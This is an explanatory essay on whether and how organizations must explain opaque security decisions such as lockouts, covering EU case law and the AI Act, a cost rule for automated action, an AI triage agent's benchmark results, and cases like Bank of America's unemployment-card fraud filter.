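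Secrecy gives less protection the more often an attacker can try. The malware developers in *Trident* don't need explanations, because they can submit one version after another and see which are detected. An employee who plans to steal client data can't experiment so freely, since one failed attempt may get her fired. The argument for keeping explanations secret is therefore stronger for insider threats, where an accused person also most needs a reason.

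The need for secrecy still gives a company no reason to prefer an opaque model. The company can keep a readable rule secret from its staff and still know why it acted. If even the security team can't explain an opaque model's score, there is no explanation to keep secret.

The company could wait until the investigation is over and then tell her. This prevents her from destroying evidence, but she stays under suspicion in the meantime, so the delay needs a fixed limit. The explanation could still help the next thief evade the rule, unless the company changes the rule first.

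An independent reviewer, perhaps an outside auditor bound to secrecy, could see everything and check that the company isn't using nationality and that similar employees get similar treatment. But the reviewer doesn't know that the auditors requested the files, and can't ask the accountant about it without revealing the suspicion. Courts have faced the same difficulty with secret evidence. If the model is opaque, the reviewer gets the same unexplained score of 0.93 as everyone else.

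A better option in most cases is to tell her what she did but not how the company noticed. If the company says "You copied 3,000 client files to an external drive between Monday and Friday", she learns nothing new about her own conduct. She learns that the company can see such copying, but not how many files would have been too many, or whether the alert came from the volume, the hour or her messages to a former colleague. She can still respond by citing the auditors' request.

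## What does the law require when a security system acts against someone?

Suppose the accountant's company is in the European Union and refuses to tell her even what she did. Whether she can force the company to tell her depends more on who made the decision and how seriously it affects her than on how opaque the detector is.

### The ban on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), the EU's highest court, read this as a prohibition in principle. An organization can therefore break the rule even if the person never objects.

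Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

The GDPR has no separate exception for security or fraud. Its recitals, which explain its aims, mention both as purposes for which a law may authorize automated decisions. Another recital accepts network security as a legitimate interest, which can justify collecting login records but isn't one of the three exceptions. A company that locks accounts automatically therefore needs to rely on a contract, a law or consent. Consent is a weak basis at work, because few employees feel free to refuse. A bank has a better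 argument when it says it can't safely carry out its contract without instant fraud checks.

Article 23 also lets EU and national laws restrict people's rights under the GDPR, for example to protect public security, investigate crime or protect other people. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and leave the essence of fundamental rights intact. Only a legislature can create one, so a company cannot do so through its privacy policy.

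### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

If that argument had succeeded, she would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan when the score was low.

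The accountant's company might similarly say that its detector only advises and an analyst decides. Under guidelines that EU privacy regulators adopted in 2018, a token review is not enough, and the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, so it applied Article 22.

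Article 22 therefore probably still applies to a company whose analyst clicks "confirm" on nearly every lockout. It is less certain how far the SCHUFA ruling applies, because it concerned a score that one company sold to another. A company that wants to rely on human review would be wise to record how often its analysts overrule the detector and what they looked at.

Security vendors also usually have a different legal role from SCHUFA. They tend to process data on a customer's behalf, so the customer is responsible for answering the accountant. A company that buys an opaque detector should therefore make sure its contract entitles it to the information it will need to do so.

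### What the explanation must contain

Article 15 lets people see the data an organization holds about them. For decisions covered by Article 22, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does.

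A phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the agency should disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that the customer could check the result. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The agency must instead explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if the calculation is complex.

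The words "actually applied" matter for post hoc explanations because an unfaithful explanation doesn't describe what the company applied. The Court wasn't discussing neural networks, though, and national courts will have to decide how much approximation to accept.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can leave out the main reason for a decision, so the accountant could receive a lawful explanation without learning why the network flagged her. But a company that can't provide even a counterfactual for a model probably can't lawfully rely on that model alone for the decision.

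If a person really made the decision, Article 15 does not guarantee the accountant an explanation of the model's logic, but she can still ask for her own data. The Court said that the phone customer could use her right of access to obtain her credit profile, and the same reasoning should cover the accountant's insider-threat score of 0.93 and the log entries about the copied files.

### Trade secrets and security secrets

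Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data when disclosure would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that a country can't settle the matter in advance with a general rule. An organization that wants to keep information secret must give it to the privacy regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR's recitals, protecting secrets shouldn't be a reason to withhold all information from the person.

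The same procedure would also work for a detector. A judge could see the thresholds, and the accountant could see a description of the copying that raised her score. But the ruling covers trade secrets and other people's personal data. A company mainly worried that thieves will learn to evade the detector would have to argue that disclosure endangers the rights of others, such as the clients whose files it holds, or find a law that restricts access under Article 23.

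### Air passengers and self-learning systems

The Court addressed opaque security systems most directly in a case about air travel. The EU's directive on passenger name records requires airlines to send booking data to a government unit in each country. The unit checks the data against police databases and against criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system.

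In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, the unit can't use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". The Court added that with such technology "it might be impossible to understand the reason" for a match, so passengers might lose their right to an effective judicial remedy, particularly if they wanted to show that the result was discriminatory.

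These reasons cover different systems. The ban itself concerns systems that change themselves, such as a rule list that is rewritten automatically every night, which is readable but not pre-determined. A deep network that nobody has changed for a year has fixed criteria, but nobody can read them. The Court's worry about remedies applies just as much to that network, so a government that used one would be taking a considerable legal risk.

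A person must also review every match individually, because the system produces a "fairly substantial" number of false positives. The unit may not pass a match to the police unless the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. The police must then give the reviewer's result precedence over the machine's. The Court requires objective criteria for this review and records that let others check it, which is more than the GDPR requires of a company's analyst.

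Before a case reaches court, the authorities don't have to reveal the criteria to the passenger, but they must make sure that the passenger can understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including how the programs work, and so must the passenger, unless there is a threat to state security.

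### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, gives people another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, the right applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for organizations that use AI, points out that the right also covers decisions in which a human is involved. Article 86 could therefore help people whom Article 22 leaves out.

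Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and most security tools aren't listed there. The annex includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but Article 86 excludes them. Under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* reports that draft guidelines make the same distinction, based on whether a system directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.

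A cybersecurity tool may still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), the draft guidance names cybersecurity systems as potential examples. Even then, the accountant would have no right to an explanation, because Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk for this reason.

The annex also leaves out fraud detection, because its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Whether a biometric check is high-risk depends on how the system works. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place login authentication outside the high-risk category, along with airport gates that compare a traveler's face with their passport photo. A gate that also searches a criminal database would be high-risk,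 and a tool that identifies people by typing rhythm without their active participation might be too.

The entry on employment matters most to the accountant. It includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says that such a system can be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the decision, provided its output heavily influences how the company evaluates workers. An insider-threat model that sends reports on named employees to human resources may well fall into this category, though a detector meant only to find stolen passwords probably doesn't.

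The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even when a private contractor runs them. A system that the police also use against ordinary crime isn't exempt.

### Which AI Act duties apply now?

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but people probably can't use it yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until December 2, 2027, including the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk. It did not change Article 86 or its start date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

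On a literal reading of Article 86, the accountant could demand an explanation today, because the article refers to Annex III, which already exists. The company could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies.

The amended transitional rule supports the company. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Every detector running today is in this group, so it would be odd if its users owed explanations now. Some old systems may stay outside Article 86 even after 2027. Vendors retrain detectors constantly, and it isn't clear whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change. Public authorities must make the systems intended for their use comply by August 2030.

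European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard appeared only in October 2026.

Other duties do apply as of December 5, 2026. Organizations must take steps to help their staff understand AI. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, apart from two on sexual imagery that started this month. One ban prevents employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, which rules out some conceivable insider-threat tools. Transparency duties began in August 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains, and cover AI that interacts directly with people. If the accountant calls the help desk and a chatbot answers,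 she should be able to tell that it is a chatbot, but these duties don't require anyone to explain why she is locked out.

### Telling someone the essence of a secret case

When a government acts on intelligence, explaining its decision can reveal a source, even if a human made the decision. European courts deal with this by separating the grounds for a decision from the evidence behind them.

The leading case is *ZZ*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2013. ZZ, a citizen of France and Algeria, had lived in Britain for about 15 years before the government refused to let him back in on grounds of public security. A special tribunal heard much of the case in closed sessions, where a security-cleared lawyer represented his interests but couldn't freely discuss the secret material with him. The tribunal ruled against him and gave its full reasons only in a closed judgment.

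The Court of Justice held that a judge must independently check whether state security prevents disclosure. If state security doesn't prevent it and the government still refuses to disclose the material, the judge must decide the case without that material. If it does, the evidence can stay secret, but the person must still learn the essence of the grounds for the decision. For example, the government might have to say that it suspects the person of helping a particular group in a particular year, without naming its source.

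The ruling on air passengers cites *ZZ* as an example to follow. The duty in *ZZ* to disclose the essence of the grounds for a decision creates a serious problem for a government that relies on an opaque model alone, because a score offers nothing to disclose beyond the number itself.

US courts have moved in a similar direction, though less firmly. In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen people challenged the No Fly List, which bars those on it from boarding flights. When they complained, the government would neither confirm that they were on the list nor give a reason. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon found that this violated their constitutional right to due process. It required the government to tell them their status and explain the reasons in enough detail for them to respond. Where the reasons were classified, it suggested an unclassified summary or disclosure to lawyers with a security clearance.

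The government then began telling US citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list, usually with a summary of the reasons. Some of the travelers appealed because the summaries left out reasons and evidence. In 2019, in *Kashem v. Barr*, the appeals court held that the new procedure had been fair enough in their cases. Under the European ruling, a person must be told at least the essence of the grounds, whereas American judges weigh each person's need for that information against national security.

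### Four security actions

Both lines of cases bind governments, not employers or banks. The accountant's rights therefore depend on the kind of action, even if the same model is used for all of them.

| Action | Strongest right in the EU | Where no right to an explanation exists |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked login | The logic of an automatic lockout with serious effects | Short delays, and lockouts that a person really decided |
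| Disabled work account | The logic of an automatic decision | Decisions by a real reviewer, at least until Article 86 takes effect |
| Refused payment | The bank's reasons for blocking a card | Cases where the reasons would endanger security or the law forbids disclosure |
| Passenger search | All the grounds and evidence, in court | The exact criteria before a court case, and secret evidence in state security cases |

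**Blocked login.** An extra password prompt or an hour's wait almost certainly isn't significant enough for Article 22, but permanently losing an account that holds years of mail probably is. The law is unclear on cases in between, such as the accountant's night without email in a foreign hotel.

Disabling an employee's work account for days and reporting her to human resources should count as a significant effect under the GDPR, since its definition of profiling includes predictions about work performance, reliability and behavior. The company could defend an automatic lockout of a few minutes as necessary to protect its files, but it would struggle to defend leaving her locked out without a real review. Once a reviewer has decided, the employee has a right to her data but not to the model's reasoning, though national employment law may require reasons if the company disciplines or dismisses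 her. In the United States, no general federal law gives employees of private companies even these protections.

**Refused payment.** When a bank blocks a card over suspected fraud, the EU's 2015 directive on payment services is more useful than the GDPR or the AI Act. It requires the bank to tell the customer about the block and the reasons for it, in advance if possible and otherwise immediately afterward. The bank doesn't have to do so if the explanation would compromise security or if another law forbids it. Money-laundering law often forbids it, because a bank that has reported a customer to the authorities mustn't reveal the report. The directive doesn't say how detailed the reasons must be, so the bank might say only "suspected fraud".

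**Passenger search.** A passenger whom officers search because of a match relies mainly on the ruling about passenger records, since the GDPR doesn't cover police work, which has its own directive. Officers can't make a decision that significantly affects her based on the match alone. A brief bag check might not count as significant, and if airport staff choose her at random, there is no judgment about her to explain. If she sues, she can see the criteria used to select her unless state security prevents it, and even then *ZZ* entitles her to the essence of the grounds.

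## When should an opaque system be allowed to act on its own?

The law gives organizations wide latitude to let software act alone, particularly when the action is brief. Whether they should do so depends on the action as well as the model. A detector that is reliable enough to ask an accountant for a second password may be far too unreliable to shut down her company's payroll server.

### What systems do without a person in 2026

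Vendors now sell AI agents to do an analyst's work unattended. These agents are programs built on language models that can look up records and take actions. Blackpoint Cyber's agent contains "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own, according to the vendor's announcement in SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). An agent's confidence is little evidence that it is right until someone has compared that confidence with actual outcomes.

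*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey of security teams by Dropzone AI, another vendor, in which 39% used AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Dropzone sells such tools, so the figures may be somewhat high. Many teams haven't written down what their AI may do. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey in which 41% of organizations used generative AI for security under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

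One reason to automate security response is that attacks are getting faster. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. These attackers used familiar methods but worked faster and hit more targets. A day after the alert, the FBI's director publicized a program called Countershift (Zurier, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, 2026). The program's first guide, the FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached.

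The FBI advises organizations to decide in advance which containment actions, such as revoking stolen credentials or isolating machines, can run automatically when set conditions are met. CISA's advice is slightly different. It recommends naming people who may carry out preapproved and tested containment actions, which speeds up the response but keeps a person involved.

### 85 false alarms in 319 harmless cases

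*SIR-Bench*, by Begimher, Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026), measured how well an agent distinguishes real incidents from harmless ones. The team replayed variations of 129 patterns from the company's incident records in test cloud accounts, which gave 794 cases. The agent caught 97.1% of the 475 real incidents, missing 14. It also treated 85 of the 319 harmless cases as real.

The paper estimates that experienced analysts catch about 85% to 90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless alerts. The agent correctly dismissed 73.4% of harmless alerts, which is within the analysts' range, and it caught a larger share of attacks. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from everyday operations rather than the same cases.

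The results also varied a lot by type of alert. The agent correctly dismissed 82.7% of harmless alerts about misconfigured systems but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. Its logs recorded actions on the cloud account and not what ran on each machine, so it often lacked the evidence to clear a file. (The figures by type imply about 100 false alarms in total rather than 85, so they don't quite fit the headline result.)

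Begimher and colleagues weight catching attacks nine times as heavily as dismissing false alarms, partly because a false alarm "wastes analyst time but causes no direct security harm". That weighting is reasonable if an analyst reads the verdict before any action is taken, but if the agent acts on the verdict itself, the 85 false alarms lead to locked accounts and isolated machines.

### A rule for when to act

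Suppose p is the probability that a login belongs to an attacker. Let C be the cost of acting against someone innocent, and L the loss that acting prevents if the attack is real. Acting costs (1 − p) × C on average, and doing nothing costs p × L. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

With L at 5,000 and some invented costs, the thresholds look like this:

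| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Act if the probability of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the session briefly | 50 | 1.0% |
| Disable the account overnight | 500 | 9.1% |
| Disable the account for a week | 5,000 | 50% |
| Shut down a machine | 20,000 | 80% |

L has to be net of the shutdown's cost, because the company pays that 20,000 whether or not there is an attack. An L of 5,000 here therefore means that the attack would have done 25,000 of damage.

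The rule applies equally to opaque and readable models, since it uses only a probability. This is a fairly good argument for letting an opaque model lock a session, because a lock does so little harm that even a weak suspicion justifies it.

The agent in SIR-Bench gives verdicts instead of probabilities, but the probabilities can be calculated from the counts. These probabilities depend heavily on what share of the alerts are real. The second column below assumes the same error rates in an organization where one alert in 100 is real.

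| | SIR-Bench (60% real) | One alert in 100 real |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack when the agent's verdict is "real" | 84% | 3.5% |
| Chance of an attack when the agent's verdict is "harmless" | 5.6% | 0.04% |

On the benchmark, a "real" verdict is just reliable enough to justify shutting down a machine. In the second organization, it justifies only the brief lock of the listed actions. Even on the benchmark, a "real" verdict about a malicious file is right only about 58% of the time, and those are the alerts for which shutting down a machine is most tempting.

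### What the rule leaves out

The accountant's score of 0.93 means a 93% chance of an attack only if the model is calibrated, so that 93 of every 100 logins with that score are attacks. Developers often train detectors on data in which attacks are far more common than in real use. If half of the training logins were attacks but only one login in 1,000 is in real use, a score of 0.93 that was calibrated on the training data corresponds to a probability of about 1.3%, which barely justifies the brief lock. A team can make this correction only if it knows how common attacks are, and it often doesn't.

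The rule also leaves open whose costs to count. A company will tend to count its own, such as 50 for a call to the help desk. If the accountant loses another 950 because she misses a deadline, C is really 1,000 and the threshold rises from 1% to 17%. The company may undercount L as well, since customers bear much of the loss when someone steals their data.

The formula also doesn't account for repeated mistakes. At a threshold of 1%, as many as 99 of every 100 people locked out may be innocent, which is tolerable if different people are locked out each time. But a model that reacts to foreign hotels and new laptops will keep locking out the same traveling staff, and the formula counts twelve locks on the accountant the same as one lock on each of twelve colleagues. An organization could raise C for someone it has recently locked out by mistake, or give less weight to a pattern it has already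 cleared.

An agent also makes an automated decision when it closes an alert without acting, although nobody gets a notice. Without the agent, an analyst often wouldn't have examined the alert carefully either. In Dropzone's survey, security teams never investigated 55% of alerts, and only 2% of organizations fully investigated every one. Kelly reports these figures from the vendor, but they are believable given that the supercomputing center gets up to 134,000 alerts a day.

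The same formula applies to closing alerts. If an analyst's check costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 5,000, it is worth doing whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.1%. Where one alert in 100 is real, an alert the agent calls "harmless" has a 0.04% chance of being an attack, so the agent could safely close it. On the benchmark that chance is 5.6%, so the check would be worth doing. Having few real attacks among the alerts therefore makes it risky to let this agent lock people out, but safer to let it close alerts.

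A system can perform well on average and still miss a serious attack. In the opinion piece *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026), a security-vendor executive, argues that agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. The example is 3CX, a phone-software company whose updates attackers used to spread malware in 2023. Malware in a supplier's genuine update can easily look harmless on a quick check.

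### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid debit cards for unemployment benefits in 12 US states. Fraud surged as thieves emptied real claimants' cards and other criminals filed false reports of theft to get more money. Until September 2020, the bank might respond to a reported theft by checking where the card had been used, looking at footage from the cash machine or contacting the cardholder.

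The bank then replaced these steps with an automated filter, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). The order settled the case with the US consumer finance regulator, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. If a report matched any of three indicators, the bank denied the claim and froze the account, so someone who reported a theft could lose access to the rest of their money. In a presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would require a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The regulator counts about 188,000 claims from people whom the bank wrongly turned down based only on the filter's results.

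In California, the denial letter mentioned fraudulent or suspicious activity but not the freeze. From December, the bank sent a separate letter about the freeze, but it was several days late and some people never got one. Those who phoned spent hours on hold, and some agents wrongly told them that the state had ordered the freeze.

To get their money back, they generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment agency, which resolved 1% of incoming calls in August 2020. The bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through politicians, lawyers, legal aid groups or the press. People went weeks or months without benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 claims it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

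The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* calls the filter a "simple set of flags", so it was not strictly opaque, and the bank's staff could presumably have read it. This didn't help the cardholders, because the letters didn't say which flag they had matched and the people they reached couldn't unfreeze the account. Even when a model is readable enough to explain its decisions, the organization still has to give those explanations to the people affected.

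Things improved from March 18, 2021, when the bank began blocking cards, a milder action than freezing accounts. It lifted the block once the person had proved their identity to the bank itself. But it kept denying claims based on the filter's results alone until June. The settlement forbids the bank to deny a claim or freeze an account solely because of an automated filter. It also requires identity checks at branches and compensation for the harm the freezes caused.

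### Two more lockouts

The Uber drivers in the Amsterdam case had even less chance to appeal. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber called the deactivations final, with no way to regain an account. One driver was interviewed before being deactivated, and the court accepted that a person had really been involved in that decision.

The court also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Six months later, another ruling found that Uber still hadn't complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, so the right to an explanation had done little for the drivers in the meantime.

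In November 2026, Google disabled a programmer's account and said that a bot had created or used it along with several others. The programmer complained on X, the post spread, and Google quickly restored the account. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that Google then gave a different reason, saying its automated systems had detected signs of possible hijacking or other abuse. Google called the ban a mistake and is making text-message checks available to more people so they can unlock their own accounts. As at Bank of America, public attention seems to have been the fastest way to get the decision reversed, and most people can't count on getting it.

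### Comparing the safeguards

An organization can limit the harm from an opaque model without making it readable. The proposals deal with different objections to opacity.

| Safeguard | Objection it answers | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible action first | An unexplained mistake does lasting harm | The person doesn't know why it happened or how to avoid it next time |
| Time limit | Someone can stay under suspicion indefinitely without grounds | The action is still unexplained while it lasts |
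| Abstention when evidence is missing | The system acts on cases it can't judge | A shortcut can produce a confident mistake even when no data are missing |
| Recorded evidence | The person has nothing specific to answer | The evidence may not be what the model reacted to |
| Prompt human appeal | Nobody can correct the mistake | A bias across many cases stays hidden, and some people never appeal |
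| Audits of closed alerts | Missed attacks never come to light | People whom the system wrongly locked out get no help |

The FBI advises starting with narrow, reversible protections and testing that a named person can undo them. Zeltser sets an agent's freedom separately for each kind of action. For example, an agent that hunts for phishing emails could read every mailbox freely but need a person's approval before permanently deleting a message. A mild action still has to work, and the FBI warns that blocking new sign-ins may not end a session already open. Any harm the action causes also has to be reversible. Bank of America could unfreeze an account, but that didn't undo an eviction.

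**Time limits** matter because a lock costs more the longer it lasts. If a lock costs the accountant 50 an hour and the probability of an attack is 3.5%, the cost rule justifies the lock only if it will last less than four hours. The company needs more evidence to keep her locked out longer. But a patient thief can wait out a lock that always expires on schedule. The FBI suggests deciding in advance which protections can lapse by themselves and which should stay until someone confirms that the risk has passed. Zeltser would also put an expiry date on the agent's authority, so that somebody has to renew it.

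**Abstention** means the system gives no verdict and passes the case on. The survey *Intrusion Detection under Incomplete Information* (2026) argues that whether evidence is sufficient depends on the decision, so the same data may justify one response but not another. An explanation doesn't make up for missing evidence. The agent in SIR-Bench might have done better on malicious files if it could have answered that its logs didn't contain enough evidence to decide.

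When a system abstains, analysts have to spend time on the case, and attackers can exploit the inaction. CISA lists disabled security tools among the signs of an automated break-in, so a system that does nothing when its logs go missing would help an intruder who had switched them off. The system could more safely alert a person and, if the stakes are high, briefly lock the session in the meantime.

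**Recorded evidence** should include the data as they stood at the time, the model version, the score, and what the system did, so that a reviewer can check the facts and rerun the case. The FBI recommends keeping login and administrative logs for at least 90 days, which would be too short if an appeal took longer.

**A prompt human appeal** has to go to someone who can reverse the decision, and it has to be available to someone locked out of her email. Google's text-message check is quick because it needs no staff. It would settle the accountant's hotel login but not the insider-threat report, which needs a human reviewer, preferably one who hasn't seen the score.

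Appeals also take staff, and organizations often automate because they don't have enough. Bank of America's filter saved it from investigating claims but filled its phone lines with people trying to undo the results. One remedy would be to cap automatic lockouts at the number the appeals desk can handle in a day, and have the system stop and alert a person when it reaches the cap. The cap could also contain a fault like the one that locked many people out of Microsoft accounts in a single weekend. But a real attack on hundreds of accounts would reach the cap too, so the person on call would need the authority to lift it at once.

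Random checks of closed alerts rarely find missed attacks, so audits should focus on closures where a mistake would do the most damage or where the agent had the least evidence, such as alerts about files on machines whose activity it couldn't see.
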